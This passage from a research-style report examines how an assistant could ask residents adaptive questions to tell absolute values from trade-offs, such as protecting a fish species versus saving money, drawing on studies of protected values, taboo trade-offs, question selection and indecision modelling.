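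In the simulations, when only one feature was unclear, notes helped during the first few questions, but the learner's estimates then got worse. An answer based on one feature doesn't show how the person balances it against the others. Asking the resident in a note to think only about the money would have the same drawback, since the assistant needs to know how they weigh money against fish.

### Counting the resident's effort

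Relaxed questions take time, so it seems sensible to prefer questions that teach a lot for the effort they require. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, divide the expected gain by the expected cost:

Rate = expected information gain / expected cost

The researchers measured how many seconds people took to answer different types of questions about whether words were positive or negative. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or negative of several words and label it, or put several words in order and mark where the positive ones ended. The researchers timed 83 people on picking and 63 on ordering, and many did both. They then simulated how quickly a program would learn from each type of question.

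| Question type | Time per question | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Order four words | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ordering four words needed the fewest questions, but picking one of four took slightly less time overall. The best choice also depended on the number of words. Picking one word from ten gave more information per question than picking one from three, but less per second.

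In the river example, the same calculation can favor the wrong conditions. Suppose a hurried question takes 10 seconds and a relaxed one takes 90. At the start, both $1,000 questions gain 0.65 bits, so the hurried one gains nine times as much per second. The learner asks it, and the resident keeps the fish. C falls to 3%, while L and S are tied at 49%. Only a relaxed question can break the tie, and it would gain 0.71 bits, or 0.0079 bits per second. Repeating the hurried question would gain only 0.09 bits, but at a higher rate of 0.0091 bits per second, so the learner repeats it even though it can't separate the two most likely explanations. If the resident refuses again, another hurried question would gain almost nothing, so the learner then asks the relaxed one, provided the resident still has time.

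Subtracting a penalty can do more damage. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, describe a general method for experiments that adapt to each participant's answers. In a variation that they simulated, the score of a question is

Score = expected information gain − k × P(the answer takes too long)

k is the size of the penalty. The questions were trivia, and the slow ones seemed to be mostly the difficult ones. Avoiding them saved time and made sense for a trivia test, because taking longer was only a cost. In the river questions, however, the resident may be slow because they are weighing the fish against the money, which is what relaxed conditions are meant to encourage.

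A yes-or-no question can yield at most 1 bit, or 0.71 bits with a 5% error rate. If the penalty for a slow question is 0.75 bits and relaxed questions are always slow, every relaxed question has a negative score, so the learner will never ask one, even when L and S are tied and no other question can separate them.

The assistant should still respect people's time. It can set a limit for the whole session, reserve part of it for relaxed questions, and compare gain per second only between questions asked under the same conditions. That would favor a clear relaxed question over a confusing one without favoring haste. Among the relaxed questions, the assistant should count only the time people need to read a screen, so that it doesn't avoid offers near a resident's own rate, which are likely to take the most thought.

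### When to stop asking

Dzyabura and Hauser stopped after 29 questions, although for 99% of respondents another question would still have given their program substantial information. They suggest stopping when the expected gain stays below a threshold for two or more questions. Gautheron and colleagues used such a threshold in their test of people's knowledge, but warn that it can end a session too soon, because a short series of questions may provide a lot of information even if the next one alone would not. Their alternative is to stop when the remaining uncertainty is low enough.

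The river assistant needs to track both expected gain and uncertainty, because a low gain doesn't always mean that the case is settled. If it has only hurried questions, the expected gain falls to nearly zero while L and S are still tied, with about 1 bit of uncertainty. The assistant could reasonably stop and call the case settled when the uncertainty falls below 0.1 bits. If the uncertainty is still above that level but the best available question has an expected gain of less than 0.05 bits, it should stop and call the case unresolved. It should also stop when time runs out.

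In the simplest version of the example, two refusals of $1,000 under relaxed conditions reduce the uncertainty to 0.05 bits, which settles the case for L. In the version with three possible rates for C, the same two refusals don't settle it, so the assistant has to ask about larger savings. If the resident wouldn't believe any larger offer, the case stays unresolved. Whether the assistant should then treat the priority as strict is a separate decision, which also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

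### Which parts researchers have tested on people

| Part of the procedure | Test on people | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions to find screening rules | 872 people (Dzyabura and Hauser) | cars they would consider |
| Choosing questions by expected gain, with a stopping rule | 200 people across two experiments (Gautheron and colleagues) | trivia |
| Directing attention to a feature | 12 people (Merker and colleagues) | a robot carrying coffee |
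| Scoring information per second | response times only; simulated learning (Martín-Urcelay and colleagues) | positive and negative words |
| Choosing the environment by expected gain | none; simulated agents (Dubey and colleagues) | searching a tree for rewards |
| Separating dislike from the cost of evaluating | none; simulated users (Zhu and colleagues) | reaching a goal on a map of linked points |

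In the trivia test, choosing questions adaptively reduced the number needed by 30–40%. But of the three studies that tested a questioning method on people, only the car survey asked about participants' own preferences. Merker and colleagues told their participants what the robot should aim for, such as keeping the cup upright and away from a laptop.

None of the six studies combines these parts to tell a protected value from a shortcut or a steep trade-off, though another study may have, since the relevant research is spread across marketing, psychology and machine learning. A first test could use participants whose decision rules the researchers already know. One group would follow a strict priority. A second would consider only the fish under time pressure and otherwise accept any saving above $300. A third would always require a saving of at least $800. The researchers could then count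 how often the program identified each group and how many questions it needed. This would test the choice of questions, but not whether relaxed conditions make people drop their own shortcuts.

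## Questioning a value that a person calls absolute

A resident who keeps the fish at every believable price may say that no benefit could justify losing a species. The assistant can then question that claim. Baron and Leshner tested how well such claims stand up to questioning in seven experiments with roughly 50 people each. They suspected that many absolute answers are overgeneralizations, like agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. Someone who says that nothing could justify sacrificing a rainforest may not have thought of a benefit as large as a cure for malaria.

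### Asking for a counterexample

In the first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as dumping trash in a river or building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction. The students said whether each was never acceptable, however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They answered "never acceptable" 57% of the time. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make those actions acceptable, and let them change their answers.

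The students thought of a benefit for 53% of their absolute answers (72% for the dam), but changed only 10% of them. Even after naming a benefit that would make an action acceptable, they usually still called it unacceptable whatever the benefits.

People who called a value absolute may have thought that the exceptions were imaginary, or that people would misjudge them in practice, so it was better never to allow any. The next experiment offered both answers to 50 other people, who chose one of them in only 13.5% of cases. In 28% of cases they said the action was wrong as a general rule but had exceptions, and in 38% they still said they could not imagine any situation in which it would be acceptable. These two views therefore account for few of the absolute answers.

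A third experiment showed why a comparison group matters. People gave up the absolute answer 40% of the time when they thought of a counterexample and 5% of the time when they couldn't. But the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57% to 54%, because people also became stricter about some actions that nobody had challenged.

In Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment, 63 people answered questions about eight actions. Some had to think of counterexamples for all eight actions, some for four and some for none. Among those who did so for four, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged actions and stayed level on the others (46% and 47%). Admitting exceptions to some values did not make people less absolute about the rest, so an assistant has to ask about each value separately.

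The kind of counterexample also matters. People in this experiment challenged 51 of their own absolute answers. In 18 cases they could think of no benefit, in 17 they named one and gave up the absolute answer, and in 16 they named one and kept it. Of the 33 benefits they named, 20 were of the same kind as the harm, such as losing some species to save more. Only 9 were clearly of a different kind, such as saving human lives. (Everyone had just answered questions about trades of the same kind, which may have put the idea in their heads.)

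A resident who would sacrifice one species to save five has given a real exception to "never". As in the dam scenario, the exception counts against an unconditional rule never to cause extinctions, but not against L. Only a counterexample involving money, or something the resident would give up for money, is evidence against L.

Asking for a counterexample may also have nudged people to change their answers. The instructions in the fourth experiment mentioned that people who say "never" could possibly imagine great enough benefits if they tried, and someone who wants to be helpful may go along with that suggestion. To check this, the assistant could ask some residents for a counterexample and others for the best reason to keep their answer, then compare how many in each group change their minds.

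### Setting one absolute value against another

In another experiment, 52 people imagined being president of the United States and having to cut government programs. They first said which cuts they could never accept. By a loose definition, 61% held a protected value against cutting the program for endangered species, and 68% held one against cutting medical aid for life-saving cancer surgery. They then considered pairs of programs in which they had protected either both programs or neither.

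Baron and Leshner could compare protected and ordinary pairs for 32 people. They were willing to put one program ahead of the other in 53% of the protected pairs, about as often as in the ordinary pairs (57%). In 66% of the protected pairs, they did not call either cut morally wrong. For protected pairs, however, they were more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23%, compared with 12% for ordinary pairs).

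People can often settle a conflict between two values they call absolute, but that doesn't show that they would sell either one. A resident who would lose the fish to pay for cancer surgery ranks surgery above fish, and may rank both above any amount of money. The assistant learns the order of the two values, since they can't both come first.

If the resident says the choice would never arise, the assistant should describe a case where it could, such as a drought that leaves the town enough water for the fish or the hospital but not both. If the resident says either choice would be wrong, no single ordering describes their values, and two separate rules may fit better.

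### Making the harm smaller or less likely

People who say they would never trade a life for money still cross a busy street to collect $1,000. Baron and Leshner based an experiment on this objection to absolute values. They asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The three possible benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the four possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species.

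For each pairing of a benefit with a harm, people rated 16 combinations of probabilities. They also said whether the wheat was acceptable if the probability of harm was low enough, or only if there was no harm. The second answer counted as a protected value, as did saying that the wheat was unacceptable even without any harm. This is how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain:

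| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 7.5% |

In 43% of the cases in which someone declared a protected value, they still approved the wheat at the smallest risk, a 1 in 10 million chance of harm. In the other 57%, they turned down a guaranteed benefit to avoid that risk. Each case is one person's judgment of one pairing, so these are percentages of judgments, not of people.

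The last experiment varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Its 52 participants answered questions about ten issues, including the extinction of an animal species, with between 1 and 125 instances of each harm. When there was a 1 in 10 million chance of a single instance, people approved more than half the time, even for harms that they said should not be allowed at any probability. Approval fell as the number of instances rose, for both protected and ordinary values. This counts against the claim, common among people with protected values, that quantity doesn't matter. But only 29 people had both kinds of values, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

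In the river example, the assistant can ask about a smaller harm, where a tenth of the fish are lost but the species survives. A resident who accepts this for $200 is protecting the species rather than each fish, and may still refuse any amount of money to let the species go extinct.

### What it means to accept a tiny risk

Baron and Leshner point out that people may treat very low probabilities as essentially zero. In that case, approving the wheat at 1 in 10 million doesn't show that they would trade a species for anything. The tolerance in the model of L has the same effect.

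A rule about acts might also allow small risks. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues against treating risking a wrong as the wrong multiplied by its probability. On this view, a person who cannot know what will happen has different actions available from one who can. Someone could therefore hold, without contradiction, that nobody may wipe out a species and approve a bridge that has a tiny chance of wiping one out.

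The wheat results count against the simplest version of the rounding explanation. If people treated a 1 in 10 million chance as zero, they should have approved the wheat even when it had only a 10% chance of doing any good, since they would see nothing to lose. But in the cases with protected values, approval fell from 43% when the benefit was certain to 13% when its chance was 10%. People still had some objection to the wheat, which may have been the harm or a dislike of genetic engineering. Seeing all 16 combinations on one screen may also have encouraged people to grade them.

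The assistant can test this better by varying both the saving and the risk. Suppose one resident would accept the certain loss of the species for $20,000, and a smaller risk of losing it for a proportionally smaller sum. Suppose another always puts the fish's survival ahead of money but ignores differences of up to 0.1 percentage points in its chance of survival.

| Resident | Highest risk accepted for $200 | Highest risk accepted for $2,000 |
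|---|---|---|
| Trade-off at $20,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Strict priority with a tolerance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Strict priority without a tolerance | none | none |

Few people will scale their answers this neatly, but if the highest risk the resident will accept rises with the saving, the resident is trading money against risk, at least within that range. If that risk stays the same, the resident is more likely to be applying a fixed tolerance.

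Starting with risks of about 1 in 10 will be more useful than starting with 1 in 10 million. A resident who accepts a 1 in 10 million chance for $200 shows only that their rate is below $2 billion per household per year, even if they value risks in strict proportion. For a town plan, that is no different from L.

Baron and Leshner also argue that a policy turns a probability into a frequency. If a country accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk on each of 1,000 rivers, and the risks are independent, it has a 63% chance of losing at least one species. The assistant can explain this to a resident who accepts the risk on one river. A resident who was rounding the risk down to zero may then withdraw their acceptance. One who was weighing the risk against the saving has less reason to, if each river brings its own saving.

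A person who makes a clear trade-off on small risks may not accept the same rate for a certain loss. Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs on small harms and extrapolating to larger ones, but leave open whether people would accept the result, so the assistant can ask them. If a resident's answers imply that $20,000 would be enough to make up for losing the whole species, and the resident rejects that figure, the assistant should record a rate for small risks only.

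### How weakly people hold these values

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held." They mean that people often stop calling a value absolute when questioned, though they may still want a very large benefit before giving it up. So some apparent cases of L are actually C with a high rate.

"Weakly held" overstates how readily people gave up their absolute answers. They kept 90% of them in the first experiment and two-thirds of those they challenged in the fourth. Baron and Leshner think that a combination of challenges might overturn most protected values, but they did not try all of the challenges on the same people. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) point to the "hard core" of answers that survived, often a majority. They suspect that strong feelings such as anger or disgust explain why some people don't yield.

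Offering specific trades has had similarly modest effects. In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, Poliquin asked 76 people about five actions, including dumping factory waste in a river, and then offered them specific trades. People gave up about 17% of their absolute answers when asked to accept or reject a trade, but only 3% when asked to name an amount. The instructions for naming an amount said that people could answer "never acceptable", and Poliquin suggests that this reminded them of their values. Mentioning that people may refuse can therefore change how many seem to hold an absolute value.

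People with protected values can also be unusually consistent. Tanner and Medin gave 78 students four environmental problems in which they could act or do nothing. One choice had a sure result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Some students read about lives saved or pollution prevented, and others about lives lost or pollution released.

Students with few protected values changed their choices with the wording. When the problems described gains, 69% acted if acting was the safe choice and 13% did if it was the gamble. When the problems described losses, 31% acted if acting was the safe choice and 69% did if it was the gamble. Most students with many protected values chose to act in each version (56% to 80%), and the wording made no significant difference.

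This contradicts Baron and Leshner less directly than it may seem. Rewording a problem gives people no new reason to change their minds, whereas a counterexample does. Tanner and Medin also counted a value as protected when people said they should act no matter how small the benefits, which differs from refusing every trade.

Other results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the dam scenario, Bartels and Medin found a reversal between naming a limit and answering yes or no. They compare it to selling an heirloom. The owner may refuse to sell it at any price, but once they decide to sell, respect for the heirloom may require them to get the best price they can.

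The reversal is uncertain. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report in *Attending to Moral Values* that Baron and Ritov tried to reproduce it online and failed. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov did confirm the older finding that people with protected values tend to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. They also argue, contrary to Tanner and Medin, that absolute duties to act are rare, since such duties could create endless obligations.

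Iliev and colleagues describe an even simpler effect of wording. People with protected values said that the amount of harm mattered in only 38% of cases when asked whether it is less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, but in 84% when asked whether it is worse for the harm to happen twice than once. The two questions are logically equivalent, so an assistant that asks about the amount of harm should use both wordings and shouldn't conclude much from a resident's answer to just one.

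### When the question itself offends

Some people object to being asked for a price at all. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock give the example of asking people how much money their children are worth, a question they find offensive as well as difficult. A taboo trade-off sets something sacred against money or another everyday good, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred things against each other.

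Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people judge others for even considering a taboo trade. They asked 228 people about a hospital director who could either save a five-year-old boy or spend $1 million on other hospital needs. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 1.5 when the director quickly decided to save the boy, but 3.4 when the director did so after long thought. When the choice was between two children, long thought instead reduced outrage from 4.4 to 3.2.

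This complicates the use of relaxed conditions. A resident may refuse money for the fish in two seconds because hesitating would feel shameful, and more time won't change that. The same resident may welcome extra time to choose between the fish and the hospital's water.

Repeated offers of money might even make people more determined. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, student political activists rated their willingness to campaign against a proposal to let people buy and sell adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives averaged about 5.6 out of 7 if they had already read a list of taboo trades and 4.4 if they had not. The experiment did not measure whether reading the list made them more likely to refuse trades, but the assistant would be wise to ask other kinds of question between offers of money.

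Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 248 people about plans that ranged from harmless to highly objectionable, such as charging black people more than white people for life insurance. People found both the best and the worst plans easy to judge. The researchers favored the explanation that people don't need to consider the details of a plan that is bad enough. An easy refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is trying to save effort.

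A general request to reflect didn't help much either. In another experiment with 274 people, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked half to think hard and list the considerations, and the other half to list their feelings. The two groups gave much the same answers. When Baron and Leshner asked people more specifically to name a great enough benefit, some changed their minds. The experiments differed in other ways, but asking for a particular benefit looks more promising than telling people to think carefully.

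Describing a trade differently can have a larger effect. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine or tragic. The assistant could say, for instance, that the money from plan B would pay for nurses to visit elderly residents. But that changes the trade, because a resident who accepts it has ranked nursing above fish and might still refuse the same sum as a rebate on their household bill. If the town doesn't intend to hire nurses, the description is also deceptive.

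### Other reasons for saying no

Many refusals have little to do with strict priorities. In the wheat experiment, people expressed fear of a slippery slope in 25% of cases, and said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm in 19%. Tanner and Medin mention an unpublished study in which people could give up 100 square miles of forest in a national park to save 1,000 square miles elsewhere. Those who declined rarely said that the trade was forbidden. They often said that the park had historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to protect parks from loggers, so they did not see the two forests as different amounts of the same good.

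Answering people's objections can change their minds. Iliev and colleagues describe a study by Tetlock of people who firmly opposed a market in human organs. The researchers added that sales would be allowed only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy transplants and protection from pressure to sell their organs. With these conditions, 40% of the opponents changed their position. They had apparently objected more to exploitation or unfairness than to the exchange of organs for money. The other 60% may have objected to the exchange itself, or to something the conditions did not address.

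People can also express a refusal as a price. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked what savings or other gains people would require to approve each objectionable plan, they classified 46% of the responses as protests: zeros from people who disapproved of the plan, unrealistically large sums, and blanks from people who also rejected the idea of payment. In a later experiment with 719 students, those who asked for $1,000 rated their willingness to accept the plan at 4.6 out of 10 on average, while those who asked for $10 million or more rated it at 1.4. A resident who says "$10 million" is probably expressing strong disapproval, so the assistant should treat that answer as "no amount" rather than as a price.

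The assistant can test each reason by removing what the resident objects to and asking again.

| Reason for refusing | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| Doubts the scenario ("There must be a way to do both") | Suppose engineers had tried every other plan and none worked. Which of these two would you choose? |
| Distrusts the people in charge | Suppose an independent body held the money and paid it directly to households. Would you accept? |
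| Fears a slippery slope | Suppose the law allowed this on one river and never again. Would you accept? |
| Objects to money as the measure | Suppose plan B saved no money but protected 40 homes from flooding. Which plan would you choose? |
| Doesn't want to take part | Would it be acceptable if the town decided without your vote? |
| Lacks information | What would you need to know? (Supply it, then repeat the question.) |
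| Refuses the trade itself | Is there any benefit, of any kind, that would be great enough? |

The assistant should follow the question about flooding with a second one about money. Suppose the resident would accept losing the fish to protect the homes, and would also give up the same flood protection to save each household $600 a year. Together, these choices suggest that they would accept losing the fish to save each household that amount, although they have never had to put a price on a species. The assistant should show them this implication before relying on it. They may reject it, or realize that they answered one of the questions carelessly.

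The reasons people give can also be rationalizations. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to separate mere disapproval from protest and from true taboo, but their six measures ranked the plans in almost the same order. People who said it was wrong to put a dollar value on a plan may just have meant that they disliked it. But the rankings used averages for each plan, so they can't show what any one person would do once the dollar value was gone. If a resident accepts the trade when the assistant removes their objection, the objection probably mattered, but if they raise a new objection each time, they are probably refusing the trade itself.

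Such acceptance is also conditional. A resident who would accept losing the fish only if the law protected every other river has not agreed to a plan without that law.

### An order for the questions

The order of the questions matters because people try to be consistent. In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, people accepted 36% of the risks to their protected values if they judged the risks first, but only 18% if they began by saying which values were absolute. The river resident has already said "no amount" and may refuse later offers partly to stand by that answer. The assistant could ask other residents about risks first to see how large this effect is.

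For a resident who has made the declaration, a sensible order is:

1. Ask why, in an open question, before showing any list of reasons. Follow up on the reason they give.
2. Ask whether any benefit would be great enough, without suggesting one.
3. Set the fish against something else that the resident has called absolute.
4. Reduce the harm, beginning with a loss of a tenth of the fish. Then ask about a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the species, for $200 and for $2,000.
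5. Show the resident any answers that conflict and ask which they stand by. In a later session, repeat the original question.

This leaves most offers of money until late, so any offense they cause affects fewer other answers. The open questions come first because a resident who has just considered trades between species may think only of more such trades.

| Question | Answer | What it supports |
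|---|---|---|
| Why? | accepts once the objection is gone | an objection to this plan, not a strict priority |
| Why? | still refuses | a refusal of the trade itself |
| Any benefit? | saving more species | L is still possible, but not an unconditional rule against causing extinctions |
| Any benefit? | saving human lives | something ranks above fish, but money may not |
| Any benefit? | a believable sum of money | a trade-off |
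| Any benefit? | none | a strict priority, a rule, or a failure to think of one |
| Fish or another absolute value? | chooses one | an order between the two |
| Fish or another absolute value? | calls both choices wrong | two rules, not a single ordering |
| A small risk? | accepts more risk for more money | a trade-off on risks |
| A small risk? | has the same limit at both prices | a strict priority with a tolerance, or a rule that allows small risks |
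| A small risk? | refuses every risk | a strict priority, a rule that covers risks, or a very steep trade-off |

Researchers have tested most of these questions separately, but the full sequence is a proposal. Baron and Leshner imagine combining their challenges into a kind of "cognitive therapy" to help people make trade-offs that policymakers can use. The assistant instead needs to find out whether the resident would trade, and it has no reason to prefer that they do.

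The assistant should therefore fix the number of challenges in advance and accept a repeated refusal as an answer. Suppose a resident means what they say, but each challenge has an independent 10% chance of making them concede out of politeness or fatigue. After five challenges, the chance of at least one concession is 41%. If the assistant kept challenging each resident until they conceded, it would eventually record a trade-off for almost everyone.

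## How a learner can misread the answers

Even if a resident answers every question carefully, the assistant's record can be wrong. The assistant interprets answers through its response models, and Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the explanations it considers, even when the right one is missing.

Suppose the list contains only L and C, with a rate of $800 under C, and neither model accounts for the time limit. A resident who uses the fish-only rule when hurried will keep the fish when a hurried question offers $1,000, but take the money when a relaxed question offers the same amount. With a 5% chance of a mistake, L and C each give this pair of answers a probability of 4.75%, so they stay tied. S would give it a probability of 90%, but the assistant never calculates this because S is not on the list. If the assistant then asks ten more hurried questions because they are quick,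 the probability of L will rise to almost 100%.

### When the right explanation is missing

A wrong model does more harm when the learner also chooses the questions. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that the learner then uses the model both to pick questions and to interpret the answers.

Suppose the assistant assumes that a resident's price rises in proportion to the number of species lost, so it asks only about losing one. The resident wants $300, and the assistant predicts that $3,000 would make up for losing ten. But the resident may want $20,000 for ten, because losing them would leave the river almost empty. The assistant can't learn this from questions about losing a single species.

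Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied the problem in simulations, including one of preference learning. The further the model was from the truth, the more the chosen questions biased the results. Assuming more random variation in the answers reduced the bias. For the river, this is a reason to assume a 10% chance of mistakes rather than 5%, even though the assistant will then learn more slowly.

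*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about moral questions in particular. The researchers simulated people choosing between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney, described by 3 to 15 features. One learner asked random questions, another chose questions by expected information gain, and a third chose the pair its current model could separate least clearly. All three assumed that people choose by a weighted sum of the features. The researchers measured how well each learner predicted 1,000 new answers after up to 50 questions, averaging over 50 simulated people.

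Some of the simulated people used if-then rules instead, such as favoring patients over 50 but ignoring their exact age. With many features, choosing questions by expected gain was only slightly better than asking at random. With few features, neither way of choosing questions was better than random, and sometimes they were worse. The advantage also shrank when people relied on features the learner knew nothing about. When the model was only slightly wrong, chosen questions still did better than random ones.

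A learner can also miss a consideration because the questions give it no chance to affect the answers. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that some priorities don't affect answers about one case at a time. Suppose the town can restore one of two rivers this year and one next year. A resident mainly wants each river to get a turn, but slightly prefers the one near home. A question about one year doesn't mention what happens in the other, so fairness favors neither river and the slight preference decides every answer. The assistant concludes that the home river always comes first, but restoring it twice would be nearly the worst plan by the resident's own standards. Asking about a whole two-year plan could correct the error, while asking more questions about single years would not.

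Newer methods try to choose questions that stay useful when the model is wrong. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* replaces Bayes' rule with a more general update that is less sensitive to errors in the model, while *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for questions that do best in the worst case. Tang and colleagues favor questions that resemble the cases the learner must later predict and whose errors are likely to offset the model's own. In three simulated tasks, their method predicted better than choosing questions at random or by expected gain alone. In two of those tasks, though, its questions were the least representative of any method's, so their resemblance to real cases cannot fully explain the better predictions.

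### When preferences shift during the questions

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who changed how they decided partway through. Some began by weighing every feature and then switched to using only the one that had mattered most to them. With five features and a switch around the 10th question, the learner that chose questions by expected gain recovered quickly, and within about 10 more questions it was more accurate than a learner that asked random ones. With ten features and a switch around the 20th or 30th question, both ways of choosing questions did no better than picking them at random for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

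The assistant still counts answers from before the change. Suppose a resident with a rate of $300 accepts a relaxed offer of $1,000 three times and then decides that the fish come first. With a 5% error rate, the three answers favor S over L by almost 7,000 to 1. The resident would have to refuse the same offer three times to bring the odds back to even. The assistant might not repeat the offer, because it has practically ruled out L and is now trying to learn whether the rate is $250 or $350.

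Real people do change their answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the choices of 404 people who decided between kidney patients in three to five sessions of 60 questions each. Six questions appeared twice per session, with the features in a new order and the patients on randomly chosen sides. On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. People who took longer also tended to be slightly less consistent, so taking longer to answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone's preference is settled.

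About half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. A similar drift could make a resident under C look like one under L. The assistant should trust the earlier answers if the drift comes from fatigue, but the later ones if people are working out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these two causes.

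This limits a remedy suggested in the 2024 simulations, discarding early answers or giving recent ones more weight. That would suit a resident who has made up their mind but would be exactly wrong for one who is tired. The assistant can repeat an important offer at the start of a later session, when the resident is fresh, and ask for their reasons if the answer has changed. A resident who was tired is likely to go back to weighing the money, unlike one who has settled on the fish.

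*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a more general limit. It considers a person who is still learning, and assumes only that their choices eventually do about as well as the best available ones. An observer can then infer which option the person prefers in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the rest. In the river example, the observer would know that a resident prefers the fish at $200, but not how close the decision was.

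### When a forced answer hides indecision

The river questions so far have offered only two answers. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people have a third option. Two groups of about 60 people answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin" and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

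In the group that had to choose, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, the figure was 89% without the flips and 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Both figures differed significantly from 83%, so the researchers could not treat undecided people's forced answers as random, or reproduce the forced-choice result by leaving those people out.

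Small differences can look decisive when people must choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but most would have flipped a coin if they could.

Flanigan and Si describe indecision with two quantities:

r = Σ ωⱼ|dⱼ|

κ = Σ ωⱼdⱼ

ωⱼ is the weight of priority j, and dⱼ is how much better option A is on that priority. The weights add up to 1. r is the total strength of the reasons on both sides, and κ is the difference between the two sides. If r is below a threshold, the person is indifferent because little is at stake. If r is above it but κ, ignoring its sign, is less than a certain fraction of r, the person is torn.

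With that fraction set at 0.25, a resident with a rate of $300 is torn over any saving between $180 and $500. If they have to choose, and they settle these cases by putting the fish first, they will keep the fish over every saving up to $500, and the assistant will record a rate of $500. That is $200 too high, even though the resident answered honestly and considered the money each time.

Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who weighted five priorities differently. A learner chose questions by expected information gain and assumed that everyone followed the logistic rule. When the simulated people did follow it, the learner's estimates were almost exactly right. The researchers then reran the same 40 sets of weights with three other ways of settling undecided cases. Whenever the simulated people had a clear view, they still answered as the learner assumed.

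| How all 40 people settled undecided cases | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that clearly favored one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

When people followed their top priority in undecided cases, the learner overweighted that priority in 38 of the 40 runs. The average excess was 0.13, so a priority whose true weight was 50% of the total would get about 63%. None of these people had a strict priority, since they made trade-offs whenever they had a clear view. The learner could not have represented a strict priority, because it considered only weighted sums. A learner that also considered L might even mistake the habit for a strict priority.

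### Why a small average can hide a serious error

Regret is how much worse the learner's choice is than the best option, judged by the person's own values. In these simulations, average regret is the average loss divided by the average gap between the best and worst options. Worst-case regret is the largest possible loss divided by the largest possible gap.

The resident whose rate is $300 but whose recorded rate is $500 shows how average and worst-case regret can differ. Suppose the town's plans are equally likely to save any amount from $0 to $2,000. The assistant chooses correctly when a plan saves less than $300 or more than $500, which covers 90% of plans. In the other 10%, it turns down plans that would have left the resident $100 better off on average, so the average loss across all plans is $10. The average gap in value between keeping the fish and taking the money is $745, so average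 regret is 1.3%. But turning down a saving of just under $500 costs the resident almost $200, which is 12% of the largest gap ($1,700).

The average is therefore reassuring only if the real decisions resemble the ones in the test. Flanigan and Si averaged over randomly generated decisions, and a slightly wrong set of weights would still get most of them right. If every plan the town is considering saves between $350 and $450, the assistant will get all of them wrong.

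Combining many residents' answers may not help either. Errors from random coin flips tend to cancel out, but if most residents settle hard cases in favor of the fish, the errors all point the same way and the town's average rate will be too high.

### Letting people say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si's remedy is to let people report indecision. With the fraction still at 0.25, a resident who is torn at $500 must have a rate between $300 and $833. If that resident were forced to choose and picked the fish, the rate would seem to be above $500, but it might not be.

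This made learning much faster in the simulations. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in its weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014. When people had to choose, it was 0.16, even though they settled undecided cases exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34, because it removed the close calls and biased the remaining answers.

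Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no further difference, so a single "undecided" button may be enough. The learner could also estimate the thresholds from the answers with hardly any loss of speed. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything and settled those cases the way the learner assumed.

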